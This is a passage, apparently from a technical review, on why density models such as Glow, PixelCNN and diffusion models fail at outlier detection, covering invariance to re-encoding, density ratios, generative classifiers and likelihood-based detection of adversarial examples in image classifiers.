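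Kamkari and colleagues also compared outliers with images that the models had generated. The CIFAR-10 flow gave SVHN images higher likelihood than its own samples in 98.6% of pairs, and the two-threshold detector separated the two sets with an AUROC of 0.950. The researchers take this as evidence against others' view that estimation error causes the inversion. But the same comparison shows that the models fit imperfectly. A flow trained on MNIST almost always gave images of clothing lower likelihood than real digits but higher likelihood than its own generated digits. Under an exact model, real and generated digits would have the same distribution of likelihoods.

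The method is also computationally demanding. The Jacobian for a 32 by 32 colour image has about 9.4 million entries, and for a 256 by 256 image it would have nearly 39 billion. Bomatter and colleagues consider the calculation manageable for restricted designs such as Glow but too demanding for modern flow-matching models.

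## Would a perfect density model detect outliers?

Most explanations of likelihood inversion attribute it to flaws in the models, such as their reliance on local pixel patterns. Le Lan and Dinh argue that even a model that matches the true density of the data exactly isn't guaranteed to detect outliers, however many dimensions the data has, because density depends on an arbitrary choice of encoding.

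### Density depends on the encoding

An input is only one representation of an object. A photograph of a dog depends on the lighting, the lens and the sensor, and a file can store that photograph as pixel values, in JPEG format or encrypted. If an invertible function f turns one representation into another, both contain the same information. Le Lan and Dinh conclude that whether an object is an outlier should not depend on how it is represented. Their principle is that, with unlimited data and model capacity, an anomaly detector should give the same result after any continuous, invertible re-encoding.

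Density violates this principle. Re-encoding the data with f divides the density by the absolute value of the determinant of f's Jacobian, according to the change-of-variables formula that flows use. Density therefore falls where f spreads points apart and rises where f packs them together.

Suppose that normal inputs are numbers between 0 and 1 with density 2x, and that a model has learned this density exactly. The density is 1.8 at x = 0.9 and 0.2 at x = 0.1, so 0.1 looks more anomalous. If we record each input as z = x⁴ instead, the density is divided by the derivative, 4x³. The new density is 2x/(4x³) = 1/(2x²), which is about 0.62 at x = 0.9 and 50 at x = 0.1. A detector that flags the least dense 5% of normal inputs would flag every x below 0.22 under the first encoding and every x above 0.97 under the second.

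With z = x², the density is 1 everywhere, so the inputs can't be ranked by likelihood. Every input also passes the typicality test, because its log-density is exactly the average. The same can happen in any number of dimensions. The Knothe–Rosenblatt rearrangement turns almost any continuous distribution into a uniform one on a cube by replacing each coordinate with its percentile given the earlier coordinates.

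Ordinary image formats involve choices of this kind. Most files store each colour value as roughly the light intensity to the power 1/2.2. Suppose one 32 by 32 image is dark, with all stored values near 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and another is bright, with all stored values near 0.8. Converting both back to intensities raises the dark image's log-likelihood by about 7,400 bits relative to the bright one's, which is more than twice the average gap between SVHN and CIFAR-10 under Glow.

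### Arbitrary scores and swapped points

Le Lan and Dinh prove two propositions about how much re-encoding inputs can change their density. Both assume that the true density is positive everywhere in a convex space of inputs.

According to the first, we can choose almost any score s(x) in advance and find a re-encoding under which the true density of every input equals its score. The score only has to be continuous and stay above some positive number. The re-encoding leaves every coordinate unchanged except the last, which becomes

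$$f(x)_D = \int_0^{x_D} \frac{p(x_1,\dots,x_{D-1},t)}{s(x_1,\dots,x_{D-1},t)}\,dt$$

The derivative of this integral is p/s. The determinant is also p/s, because no other coordinate changes, and dividing p by p/s gives s. The example with z = x⁴ uses this construction with the score s(x) = 1/(2x²). For a colour image with 3,072 values, transforming just one of them is enough to produce any ranking we choose.

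For example, suppose a region A of normal inputs holds 5% of the probability mass, and let s be 0.1 inside A and 1 elsewhere, with a smooth transition at the edge. A density threshold can then flag the normal inputs in A while accepting every true outlier. The typicality test fails in the same way, because the average log-density is about −0.12, which is close to 0, the value outside A, and far from −2.30, the value inside it.

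Fixing the distribution in advance, as a flow does when it maps images to a standard Gaussian, does not prevent this in two or more dimensions. The second proposition shows that for any normal input and any outlier, some re-encoding swaps their densities and leaves the overall distribution unchanged. The proof first maps the distribution to a uniform one and draws a ball around the midpoint of the two points. It then rotates the inside of the ball, by half a turn at the two points' distance from the centre, decreasing to zero at the edge. This swaps the points but preserves volume, so the distribution stays uniform, and undoing the first map restores the original distribution. Two flows could therefore both map images to a perfect standard Gaussian but differ in which of two images they place nearer its centre.

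Le Lan and Dinh also give an example with ordinary colour values, in an image of 125 by 125 pixels:

- Almost all the pixels are nearly black, with three colour values spread evenly between 0 and 10.
- About one pixel in 1,000 is white, with values between 255 and 256.
- One in 10,000 is dark grey, with values between 10 and 11.

The black region of colour space has 1,000 times the volume of the white region, so black and white pixels have the same density, about 0.001, while grey pixels have a density of 0.0001. A person would pick out the 16 or so white pixels, but a density threshold and the typicality test both flag only the one or two grey pixels, which look black.

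The grey pixels are rarer than the white ones, so density isn't simply wrong here. A viewer groups all the near-black shades together and finds white unusual compared with that group, whereas density compares equal volumes of colour space. Re-encoding the colours doesn't change a group's probability mass, but someone has to choose the groups.

### Should the result survive re-encoding?

The principle of invariance is the weakest part of the argument. In *The hidden assumptions and pitfalls of density based anomaly detection*, an essay for appliedAI, Abu Zaid (2022) says that reviewers for the machine learning conference ICLR rejected an earlier submission of the paper mainly because they disagreed with this principle, although they welcomed the challenge to current practice. Abu Zaid agrees with the reviewers.

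In the essay's counterexample, each particle has a state between 0 and 1. The states are spread evenly, except that one of several equal intervals has half the density of the others. Scientists want to find this sparse interval, but their instrument only shows which of two particles has the higher state. So for each particle, they record the share of other particles with a lower state. These shares are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 wherever the sparse interval is, so no amount of data can reveal where that interval is.

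The shares are a continuous, invertible re-encoding of the states, so a detector that satisfied the principle would have to fail on the original states too, even though the sparse interval is visible in any histogram of them. Abu Zaid shows that in one dimension such a detector amounts to a fixed set of percentiles, chosen before any data arrive.

In two or more dimensions, even that option is unavailable. Le Lan and Dinh's second proposition provides a re-encoding that swaps a normal input with an outlier and leaves the distribution unchanged. A detector that depends only on the distribution of normal data must flag the same region before and after the re-encoding, but the principle requires the flagged region to move with the points. Both conditions can hold only if the detector flags everything or nothing.

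Le Lan and Dinh support the principle by analogy with classification, where a perfect classifier should work equally well on any invertible encoding of its inputs. But a classifier learns from labelled examples, which keep their labels when re-encoded. A detector trained only on normal data has no labelled outliers to learn from, so it can't be expected to satisfy the principle. Its failure to do so shows that it needs other information, either a well-chosen encoding or a description of the outliers.

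It may be more practical to require invariance only to the known symmetries of a problem, as Shell Nº5's blog post *Anomaly Detection and Invertible Reparameterizations* (2020) suggests. For a system of particles, for instance, the density should stay the same when the whole system is rotated. Particle physicists face the broader problem when they look for unknown physics by selecting collisions of low probability density. They must first decide which quantities to measure, and *Anomaly detection under coordinate transformations* warns that this choice can affect the sensitivity of the search.

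Le Lan and Dinh concede that their construction does not apply directly to discrete inputs. Re-encoding images made of whole numbers changes how each image is represented but not its probability. PixelCNN assigns such discrete probabilities and still gives higher ones to SVHN than to CIFAR-10, so the inversion isn't just an artefact of using densities. Some arbitrary choices remain, such as how to round colour values or how to divide a text into pieces.

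### If the two sources never overlap

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, reach the opposite conclusion about why detection fails, attributing likelihood inversion purely to estimation error. Like Kamkari and colleagues, they think it reasonable to assume that CIFAR-10 and SVHN have disjoint supports, meaning that no image could come from both. A perfect model of CIFAR-10 would then assign zero density to SVHN's house numbers and separate the two datasets with an AUROC of 1. Re-encoding the images could not change this, because zero density multiplied by any volume factor is still zero.

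The error can be tiny. Suppose there are a million normal images, all equally probable, and 100 outliers that should have probability zero. A model mistakenly gives the outliers one ten-thousandth of the total probability, split equally among them. Each outlier now has a probability of 10⁻⁶, slightly more than each normal image. The average log-likelihood of normal images falls by only 0.0001 nats, and the model generates an outlier about once in 10,000 samples. Held-out likelihood and generated samples would both look almost perfect. Zhang and colleagues think something similar could happen with real images, because far fewer combinations of pixels make a smooth picture than a textured one.

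Le Lan and Dinh answer that even the slightest Gaussian noise makes the supports overlap, since a Gaussian is positive everywhere. That is true, but supports that overlap only through such noise are almost the same in practice as disjoint ones, so the overlap does little to explain the high likelihood of house numbers. The lookup table with a narrow Gaussian around each stored image also had positive density everywhere, yet it gave images far from the stored ones an extremely low likelihood.

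Zhang and colleagues argue for disjoint supports partly by showing what overlap would imply. If the supports overlap, no detector can separate the two sources without error, and an inaccurate model can separate them better than the true density. To demonstrate the second point, they treated a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 as the true source of the data and trained a second Glow on 40,000 of its samples. The second model was a worse density model, with 3.67 bits per dimension compared with 3.45 for the first. But it separated the first model's samples from CelebA faces with an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.96 for the true density.

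Zhang and colleagues regard such consequences as questionable. But Just and Ghosal had already shown, using flows, that a better fit can come with worse detection. The demonstration doesn't establish whether the supports of real datasets overlap, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption of disjoint supports can't be tested.

Zhang and colleagues also object to defining normal inputs as those in the typical set. Take 100 independent coin flips, each with a 75% chance of heads. A typical sequence has about 75 heads. The sequence of 100 heads falls outside the typical set, although it is about 850 billion times as probable as any particular sequence with 75. Replacing one typical sequence with the all-heads sequence gives a set of the same size that holds more probability. The typical set's small size and high probability are therefore not enough to justify using it as the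 boundary. They suggest that the typicality test works on images because it corrects a known estimation error, in which models assign too much likelihood to some outliers.

### No detector works against every outlier

Zhang and colleagues prove that even with a perfect model of normal data, every score computed from a single input fails against some source of outliers. They construct a different distribution whose scores are distributed the same way as those of normal data. For example, if normal data comes from a two-dimensional standard Gaussian, we can move each sample onto the line x₁ = x₂ while keeping its distance from the origin. The samples then form a line instead of a round cloud, but their log-densities have exactly the same distribution as before, so likelihood and the typicality test both have an AUROC of 0.5 against them. Another score might detect these outliers, but it would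 fail against others.

Researchers have also studied whether a detector can be learned from examples of normal data. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) proves that this is impossible in general if outliers can come from any source. Under mild conditions, it remains impossible for limited families of detectors even when the normal and outlier sources never overlap. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, extend the second result to detectors of any form. They also allow the number of training examples needed to vary between pairs of sources. Any finite set of examples fits infinitely many distributions of normal data, and knowing only that the sources don't overlap doesn't tell us how far normal data extend beyond the examples.

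When the supports are disjoint, a perfect density model would detect outliers, but without further assumptions, no amount of training data guarantees a detector nearly as good.

Garov and Chaudhuri find that detection becomes learnable if the two supports are more than a known distance τ apart. Their method accepts only inputs that could not be outliers under any pair of sources consistent with the training examples, which here means accepting everything within τ of a training example and flagging the rest. The detector never misses an outlier, and its false alarms become rarer as examples accumulate. If the normal data also fit inside a region of known size, some fixed number of examples is always enough, although the number of balls of radius τ needed to cover a region can grow exponentially with the dimension. Detection is also learnable if the supports are disjoint and one of the two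 densities changes smoothly enough.

Distance and smoothness both depend on the encoding, since re-encoding the data can shrink the distance or make a smooth density jagged. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may work in practice because real data and benchmarks happen to have such convenient properties.

### The best score is a ratio

If we know the density q of the outliers as well as the density p of normal inputs, the Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistics gives the best possible score:

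$$r(x) = \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

Flagging the inputs with the highest r catches the largest possible share of outliers at every false alarm rate, and so gives the highest AUROC. Flagging a small region raises the false alarm rate by the region's probability under p, and the share of outliers caught by its probability under q. For a fixed false alarm rate, we therefore catch the most outliers by starting with the regions where q is largest relative to p.

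Re-encoding the inputs multiplies p and q by the same volume factor, so their ratio does not change. The ratio also ranks inputs in the same order as the probability that each is an outlier, which Bayes' rule gives from p, q and the share of outliers among all inputs.

If the outliers are uniformly distributed, q is constant and r is proportional to 1/p, so a threshold on p alone is optimal. Bishop interpreted his rule this way in 1994. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) extends his result from a single decision to the whole ranking, and therefore to the AUROC.

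Even with a perfect model of normal data, detection depends heavily on the assumed distribution of outliers. Suppose normal data has density 2x. If the outliers are uniform in x, a detector that flags low density in x has an AUROC of 2/3, the highest any score can achieve. If they are uniform in z = x⁴ instead, the same detector has an AUROC of 1/3, which is worse than guessing, and the best detector flags low density in z.

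A uniform distribution over pixel values produces static, so a threshold on pixel density is the ideal detector of random noise. This helps explain why likelihood detected noise so reliably in the experiments but failed to detect images of house numbers.

Bishop's rule is optimal when outliers are uniformly distributed, but it is also optimal for some other outlier distributions. For example, if normal data follow a standard Gaussian and outliers follow a wider one with the same centre, the rule is still optimal because q/p rises as p falls. If the outliers instead follow a narrower Gaussian with that centre, q/p rises with p. The best detector then flags the inputs with the highest density, and Bishop's rule gives the worst possible ranking. This happens in the earlier example where outliers had half the variance of normal data.

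Järve and colleagues suspect that some transformation can always make the outliers uniform. The Knothe–Rosenblatt rearrangement does this whenever q is positive throughout the space. But building it requires knowing q, and anyone who knows q can compute the ratio directly. Järve and colleagues also test whether density detects outliers better when computed on a network's learned features than on pixels.

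Abu Zaid lists looser conditions under which thresholding p is reasonable. Outliers should be rare, overlap little with normal data, and not be concentrated in one place. Images of house numbers probably violate the last condition, since they fill only a small part of the space of possible images.

Le Lan and Dinh disagree with Zhang and colleagues about whether the true density of CIFAR-10 is positive on house numbers. But both groups hold that judging a detector requires some assumption about where outliers come from, and that a ratio of densities is a good way to state it. Le Lan and Dinh favour ratios because re-encoding the data doesn't change them and because the user has to make the assumption explicit. Zhang and colleagues add that a ratio built for one source of outliers is less able to detect those from other sources. In practice, the true density of outliers, q, is unknown, so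 researchers who use ratios substitute another model of images.

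## What does maximum likelihood training fail to teach?

A generative classifier learns a density p(x|y) for the inputs of each class y, then uses Bayes' rule to pick the most probable class. It also gives the whole image a likelihood, which could in principle be used to reject images that fit none of the classes. *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* (Fetaya, Jacobsen et al., 2019) argues that maximum likelihood training works against this use, because the objective only weakly penalizes a model for failing to tell classes apart or for placing density on the images that lie between them.

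### The cost of ignoring the label

For a model of images x together with their labels y, maximum likelihood minimises a loss with two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[-\log p(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}[-\log p(x)] + \mathbb{E}[-\log p(y\mid x)]$$

The input term measures how well the model predicts pixels, and the label term measures how well it classifies. If a model gives each of CIFAR-10's ten labels a probability of 1/10, its label term is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits per image, while a perfect classifier's is zero. At 3.47 bits per dimension, the input term is about 10,700 bits per image. Learning to classify perfectly would therefore reduce the loss by about 0.03%.

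Maximum likelihood training penalizes confident mistakes more than ignorance. If a model gives the correct label a probability of one in a million, the label term for that image is 20 bits, and this term has no upper limit. A model whose classes overlap avoids this risk, and the overlap adds at most 3.3 bits to the label term.

In practice, giving a model the class label hardly improves the likelihood it assigns to images. *PixelCNN++* (Salimans, Karpathy and colleagues, 2017) reported 2.92 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 without labels and a slightly worse 2.94 with them, because the model with labels overfitted more easily. *Conditional Image Generation with PixelCNN Decoders* (2016) used the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, where a label provides at most 10 bits of information about an image, or 0.003 bits per colour value. Adding labels barely changed the likelihood, but the generated images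 looked much better.

A model that matched the joint distribution of images and labels exactly would maximize the expected log-likelihood and also classify as well as possible. But real models probably fall short of this optimum by hundreds of bits per image, and an error of 3.3 bits in the label term would be only a small part of that shortfall.

### Accuracy against likelihood

Fetaya and colleagues trained a version of Glow whose noise vector follows a mixture of ten Gaussians, one for each class. With maximum likelihood alone, it classified 56.8% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. They then tried a loss that favours classification:

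$$\text{loss} = -\frac{\log p(x\mid y)}{D} - \log p(y\mid x)$$

Here D is the number of values in the image, so one nat in the added label term counts as much as 3,072 nats of likelihood. This raised the accuracy to 83.2%. A variant that keeps the class information in a small part of the noise vector reached 84.0%.

Ardizzone, Rother and colleagues (2020) made a similar comparison with another flow in *Training Normalizing Flows with the Information Bottleneck for Competitive Generative Classification*. The table shows both sets of results, along with those for a PixelCNN++ that Fetaya and colleagues trained as a check.

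| Model of CIFAR-10 | Training loss | Accuracy | Bits per dimension | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow | Likelihood | 56.8% | 3.47 | Fetaya and colleagues |
| Glow, split noise vector | Likelihood and labels | 84.0% | 3.53 | Fetaya and colleagues |
| PixelCNN++ | Likelihood | 25.5% | 3.05 | Fetaya and colleagues |
| PixelCNN++ | Likelihood and labels | 85.8% | 3.34 | Fetaya and colleagues |
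| Flow | Likelihood | 38.3% | 4.81 | Ardizzone and colleagues |
| Flow | Likelihood and labels | 89.7% | 5.25 | Ardizzone and colleagues |
| Flow | Labels only | 91.3% | 17.27 | Ardizzone and colleagues |

The two groups prepared their data differently, so their bits per dimension are comparable only within each group. For Glow, the better classifier needs 0.06 more bits per dimension, or about 184 more bits per image. That difference is more than fifty times the most information the label could carry, so ranking by likelihood would favour the model that misclassifies 43% of the images.

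Ardizzone and colleagues explain the poor accuracy geometrically. Maximum likelihood draws each image's noise vector towards the centre of its own class, but nothing pushes it away from the other centres, so the centres tend to collapse together. The label term supplies the missing repulsion, because

$$p(y\mid x) = \frac{p(x\mid y)\,p(y)}{\sum_{y'} p(x\mid y')\,p(y')}$$

and the other classes appear in the denominator. Without any class information, their flow scored 4.80 bits per dimension, almost the same as the 4.81 it scored with classes.

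Training on labels improved classification but not outlier detection. When Ardizzone and colleagues applied the typicality test to single images, the average AUROC over four sets of outliers was 0.739 for the flow trained by likelihood alone, 0.688 for the one trained on both likelihood and labels, and 0.613 for the one trained only on labels.

### Why a wrong label does not look like an outlier

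Suppose we give a generative classifier a photograph of a dog and compute its likelihood as a cat. If the model separates the two classes well, we might expect this likelihood to be unusually low. Fetaya and colleagues show why it isn't. With C equally common classes, the correct class gets a probability of at least 1 − δ if its log-likelihood exceeds that of every other class by

$$\log C + \log\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}$$

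For ten classes and δ = 10⁻⁵, this margin is about 14 nats, or 20 bits. (Fetaya and colleagues give it as "about 6", which is the value in base-10 logarithms.) A model can therefore be 99.999% certain of the class when the image is only 20 bits less likely under a wrong label.

Likelihoods vary far more than that between images. About 21% of CIFAR-10 test images scored worse than 4.0 bits per dimension, the threshold Fetaya and colleagues used for detection. Those images are at least 1,400 bits less likely than the average one. A likelihood threshold therefore can't reject the dog labelled as a cat without also rejecting many correctly labelled photographs.

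Much wider margins would solve this, but maximum likelihood training penalizes them unless the classifier is nearly perfect. If a model with 84% accuracy always separated the classes by 1,000 nats, even when it was wrong, its mistakes would add an average of 160 nats per image to its loss. Ignoring the classes altogether would add only 2.3 nats.

The information about the label is still there, and a ratio brings it out:

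$$\log p(x\mid y) - \log p(x) = \log p(y\mid x) - \log p(y)$$

Subtracting log p(x) removes the thousands of bits that describe the pixels, so a very low ratio reveals a wrong label. But the probabilities p(y|x) always add up to one over the known classes, so for an image that belongs to none of them, the ratio has the same weakness as an ordinary classifier.

### Images halfway between two classes

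Fetaya and colleagues also tested images that belong to no class. They took two images x₀ and x₁ from different classes and blended them pixel by pixel:

$$x_\alpha = \alpha x_1 + (1-\alpha)x_0$$

The experiment used only pairs in which the model classified both images correctly and both passed the likelihood threshold. It then measured the likelihood of blends of the two images at 100 values of the mixing weight α between 0 and 1. A good detector should reject the blends in the middle, which look like double exposures.

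On MNIST, the threshold accepted every real test digit but accepted every blend in only 0.5% of 1,487 pairs. On CIFAR-10, it accepted 78.6% of real test images, yet it accepted every blend in all 1,179 pairs. On average, the blends had slightly higher likelihoods than the real photographs. Fetaya and colleagues conclude that the model "mashes" the classes together, which they say explains why an attack that moves along such paths defeated the CIFAR-10 model but not the MNIST one.

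Merged classes may not be the only reason, because blending two unrelated images also lowers contrast, which raises likelihood. A standard Gaussian has no classes to merge, but a blend halfway between two independent samples from it still has half their variance. In the earlier example, halving the variance raised the log-likelihood by 768 nats.

To find out why the two datasets behave differently, Fetaya and colleagues combined them by replacing the black backgrounds of MNIST digits with greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs. The digits can be recognised from the same pixels as easily as before, but the whole images are much harder to model. Blurring the photographs makes the task more like ordinary MNIST.

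They trained a model on each version, using the loss that favours classification. Accuracy stayed at 98% to 99%, while the score rose from 1.10 bits per dimension on plain MNIST to 1.67 with strongly blurred backgrounds, 3.30 with slightly blurred ones and 4.58 with sharp ones. With sharp backgrounds, the blends behaved as they had on CIFAR-10. So likelihood can fail to flag blends even when the classifier is almost always right.

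Fetaya and colleagues blame entropy unrelated to the class. They say that on MNIST the label accounts for a large part of the uncertainty about the pixels. This can't be literally true, because a label with ten possible values removes at most 3.3 bits. At 0.95 bits per dimension, one of their MNIST images takes about 970 bits to encode, so the label's share is at most 0.3%, about ten times its share on CIFAR-10. MNIST's plain background probably matters more. Blending two digits produces half-grey strokes on black, which are rare in MNIST, whereas a textured photograph contains every shade of grey.

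Zimmermann, Schott and colleagues (2021), in *Score-Based Generative Classifiers*, repeated the test with a diffusion model and 500 pairs of CIFAR-10 images. This time, the likelihood generally dipped between the two images in a pair. They also trained their model by maximum likelihood, so the objective alone does not explain the earlier result. The model was still vulnerable to adversarial examples.

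### Mode covering and the reverse KL divergence

Fetaya and colleagues suspect that likelihood fails to flag outliers because of mode covering. Maximum likelihood minimises KL(data||model), which barely penalises density in the gaps between real images. The reverse divergence, KL(model||data), averages over the model's own samples:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{model}\,\|\,\text{data}) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{model}}\big[\log p_\theta(x) - \log p_{\text{data}}(x)\big]$$

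Suppose a model of CIFAR-10 puts 1% of its mass on blends that never occur in the data and is otherwise exact. KL(data||model) is then −log 0.99, or only 0.01 nats, but KL(model||data) is infinite. The same applies to labels. If the model puts mass on dog photographs labelled as cats, the reverse divergence penalises it heavily, because such pairs have almost no density in the data. (Fetaya and colleagues swap the two divergences in some passages.)

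The reverse divergence has the opposite fault. A model that generated perfect CIFAR-10 horses and nothing else would have an infinite KL(data||model) but a KL(model||data) of only log 10, or 2.3 nats. An outlier detector based on this model would flag the other nine classes. *CoDMD* (2026), a paper on video generation, proves that if the data consist of separate groups and the model can match only one, the reverse divergence is lowest when it matches the largest, with no further penalty for missing the others.

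Nobody can minimise the reverse divergence directly, because it requires the density of the data. Fetaya and colleagues tried an indirect method, Flow-GAN, which trains a flow against a second network, as in a GAN, but they found it very hard to train. They also tried to limit the penalty for confident mistakes, first by replacing the Gaussians with heavier-tailed distributions and then by treating a small share of the labels as random, but neither change helped much.

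Even successful adversarial training can ruin a flow's likelihood. In *Flow-GAN*, which introduced the method, Grover, Dhar and Ermon (2017) trained the same flow on CIFAR-10 in three ways. Maximum likelihood gave 3.54 bits per dimension, adversarial training 8.53 (worse than uniform guessing), and a mixture of the two 4.21. The ranking was reversed for the Inception score, a measure of generated images for which higher is better: 2.92, 5.76 and 3.90, respectively.

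More recent work has made adversarial losses much easier to use. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Discriminative Optimization*, start with a trained diffusion model and keep a frozen copy of it, p_ref. They then fine-tune the original so that

$$d(x) = \sigma\!\left(\log\frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}\right)$$

is high for real images and low for images that the frozen copy generates. The likelihood ratio takes the place of the second network, so there is no separate opponent to train. On CIFAR-10 with class labels, this improved the FID from 1.85 to 1.30. It improves generated images, but the resulting density may be less suitable for detecting outliers. In practice, Zheng and colleagues scale down the log ratio, and they show that the ideal solution then overshoots the data distribution.

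### How well newer generative models classify

Researchers had improved accuracy with hybrid losses before diffusion models became common. *Residual Flows for Invertible Generative Modeling* (2019) gives log p(x) a weight below 1, because an image has far more dimensions than a label. *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (2019) trains an ordinary classifier architecture to model images as well as labels, and reaches 92.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10. *Hybrid Discriminative-Generative Training via Contrastive Learning* (2020) raises this to 94.6%. The last two are energy-based models, which have no normalised likelihood, so nobody can tell how much likelihood was lost in exchange for the accuracy.

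Zimmermann and colleagues trained a diffusion model that provides more direct evidence against the objection. Its loss had no separate label term, and they classified each image by computing its likelihood under each of the ten labels and choosing the label that gave the highest. The model classified 95.04% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly at 3.11 bits per dimension, while a comparable ordinary classifier reached 95.42%. A model can therefore learn to tell classes apart through maximum likelihood training, and the trade-off in the earlier flows must depend partly on the type of model.

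Later diffusion classifiers mostly add noise to the image, have the model predict that noise once for each class, and choose the class with the smallest error, rather than computing the likelihood itself. This error approximates a bound on the log-likelihood, but with different weights for different noise levels. The weighting may help, since fine pixel detail contributes heavily to the likelihood but helps little in identifying the class.

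Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, compared such models, and autoregressive ones for text, with ordinary classifiers on five benchmarks whose test data differ from the training data. The generative classifiers did best on all five. For example, on images of cells from a hospital that had supplied no training data, they scored 90.8%, compared with 78.3% for the best ordinary classifier. When the test data came from the same source as the training data, they also did best on three of the five, but on a set of online comments they scored 79.8%, against 90.6%.

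Li and colleagues attribute the advantage of generative classifiers to the need to model the whole input. An ordinary classifier can stop learning once a shortcut, such as the way one hospital stains its slides, predicts most labels. Fetaya and colleagues had seen the need to model the whole input as a weakness, because most of what the model must learn has nothing to do with the class.

On larger images, generative classifiers still trail ordinary ones. Chen, Inouye and Gao (2025), in *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier*, compared several on 100 classes of ImageNet:

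| Classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Flow | 51.1% |
| Autoregressive model | 83.3% |
| Autoregressive model, smoothed likelihood | 88.3% |
| Autoregressive model, fine-tuned against wrong labels | 88.7% |
| Autoregressive model, both changes | 89.7% |
| Diffusion model | 90.3% |
| ResNet-50 (ordinary classifier) | 91.9% |
| ViT-B/16 (ordinary classifier) | 94.2% |

Chen and colleagues suggest that the plain autoregressive model classifies poorly partly for the reason Fetaya and colleagues gave. Their fine-tuning raises an image's likelihood under its correct label and also lowers it under a wrong one, which maximum likelihood training does not do. But smoothing, which combines the likelihoods of several slightly altered copies of the image, improved accuracy almost as much without further training. Much of the shortfall therefore came from noise in the likelihoods rather than from a failure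 to learn the classes.

Generative classifiers also need a lot of computation, because they must evaluate every candidate class. The diffusion model needed about 415 trillion operations per image, roughly 100,000 times as many as ResNet-50. Chen and colleagues reduced the autoregressive model's operations to under 5 trillion per image by discarding unlikely classes early, with an accuracy of 89.3%.

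In *Joint Flow Matching*, McAlister and Szymanski (2026) avoid evaluating the classes one by one. Their model turns noise into an image while turning the label into noise. Running the model backwards from an image recovers the label. It classified 90.7% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, but its generated images had an FID of 33.55, far worse than those of specialised generators. McAlister and Szymanski attribute this to the trade-off in using one model for both tasks.

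## Can likelihood detect adversarial examples?

One explanation for adversarial examples is that natural images form a thin surface, or manifold, in the space of all possible images, and the attacker's change pushes an image slightly off it. The classifier had no training examples off the manifold, so its answers there are unreliable. If this "off-manifold" conjecture is right, a good density model should give adversarial examples low likelihood, and Bishop's threshold would detect them even when people see nothing wrong.

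There was some reason to hope that likelihood could detect adversarial examples, because it had detected random noise almost perfectly and an adversarial change is often a faint, noise-like pattern. But likelihood had already failed on images of house numbers, which weren't designed to evade it, and an attacker can adapt to the detector.

### PixelDefend

In *PixelDefend* (2017), Song, Nowozin and colleagues tested the conjecture with a PixelCNN trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs. They attacked a classifier with 92% accuracy by changing each colour value by at most 8 levels out of 255, which people can barely see. The altered images had systematically lower log-likelihoods than the originals, although the PixelCNN had no information about the attacks or the classifier.

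They turned this into a statistical test by ranking each new image among the N training images. If T training images have a likelihood no higher than the new image's, then

$$p = \frac{T+1}{N+1}$$

With 50,000 training images, a new image with a higher likelihood than only 499 of them has a p-value of about 0.01. The test worked best against attacks that make larger changes. Random noise of the same size also lowered the likelihood, although the classifier still got 87% of the noisy images right. The test therefore responded to small alterations in general, whether or not they fooled the classifier. Song and colleagues also observed that changes that raise the likelihood under PixelCNN are harder to detect than changes that lower it.

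PixelDefend also uses the model to repair images. It goes through an image one colour value at a time, replaces each value with the most probable one within 16 levels of it, and passes the result to the classifier. Under the strongest attack tested, this raised an ordinary classifier's accuracy from 0% to 46%. Combining it with adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training data, gave about 70%, compared with 32% for the best classifier with adversarial training alone.

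### Classifiers that compare likelihoods

PixelDefend still relies on an ordinary classifier to label the repaired image, whereas a generative classifier labels an image using its own model of each class. Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2018), in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, argued that this should make attacks easier to catch. To pass as a dog, a picture of a cat would need a high likelihood under the model of dogs, and a good model would give that only to pictures that look like dogs.

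They built such classifiers from variational autoencoders and added three detectors. The first rejected images with a low log p(x), and the second those with a low log p(x, y) for the predicted label y. The third did not use likelihood and rejected images whose class probabilities were unusual for the predicted class. They set each detector's threshold to reject 5% of the ordinary training images.

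The generative classifiers were generally harder to fool than ordinary ones, but the likelihood detectors did less well. On MNIST, they caught attacks once the changes reached 0.3 of the brightness range, which people can easily see. For photographs, Li and colleagues used only CIFAR-10's aeroplanes and frogs, because their purely generative classifiers labelled fewer than half of the images correctly with all ten classes. Even on this easier task, likelihood failed to detect attacks that changed colour values by up to 0.1 of the range, although people could see the distortion. To handle all ten classes, Li and colleagues gave the generative classifier features from an ordinary recognition network instead of pixels.

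Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, trained a separate variational autoencoder for each digit. To classify an image, their model searches each autoencoder for the code that best explains it, starting from 8,000 random codes, and compares the resulting bounds on the likelihood.

This design gives a simple guarantee. The bound falls with the squared distance between the image and its reconstruction. Let r be the distance from an image to the best reconstruction by the correct autoencoder, and d the distance to the nearest image that any other autoencoder can produce. A change of length ε can raise the first distance to at most r + ε and lower the second to no less than d − ε. If we ignore a term that penalises improbable codes, the label therefore stays correct whenever

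$$\varepsilon < \frac{d-r}{2}$$

The guarantee assumes that the search finds the best codes. On MNIST, with pixel brightness scaled from 0 to 1, the guarantee covered changes of length 0.69 on average, where length is the square root of the summed squared changes in brightness.

Attacks gave a higher estimate of the model's robustness. With changes of length up to 1.5, slightly more than it takes to turn two black pixels white, the model kept 80% accuracy against every attack tested. A well-known adversarially trained network kept 35%, and an ordinary network kept 8%. The changes that did fool the model tended to produce digits that people also found ambiguous.

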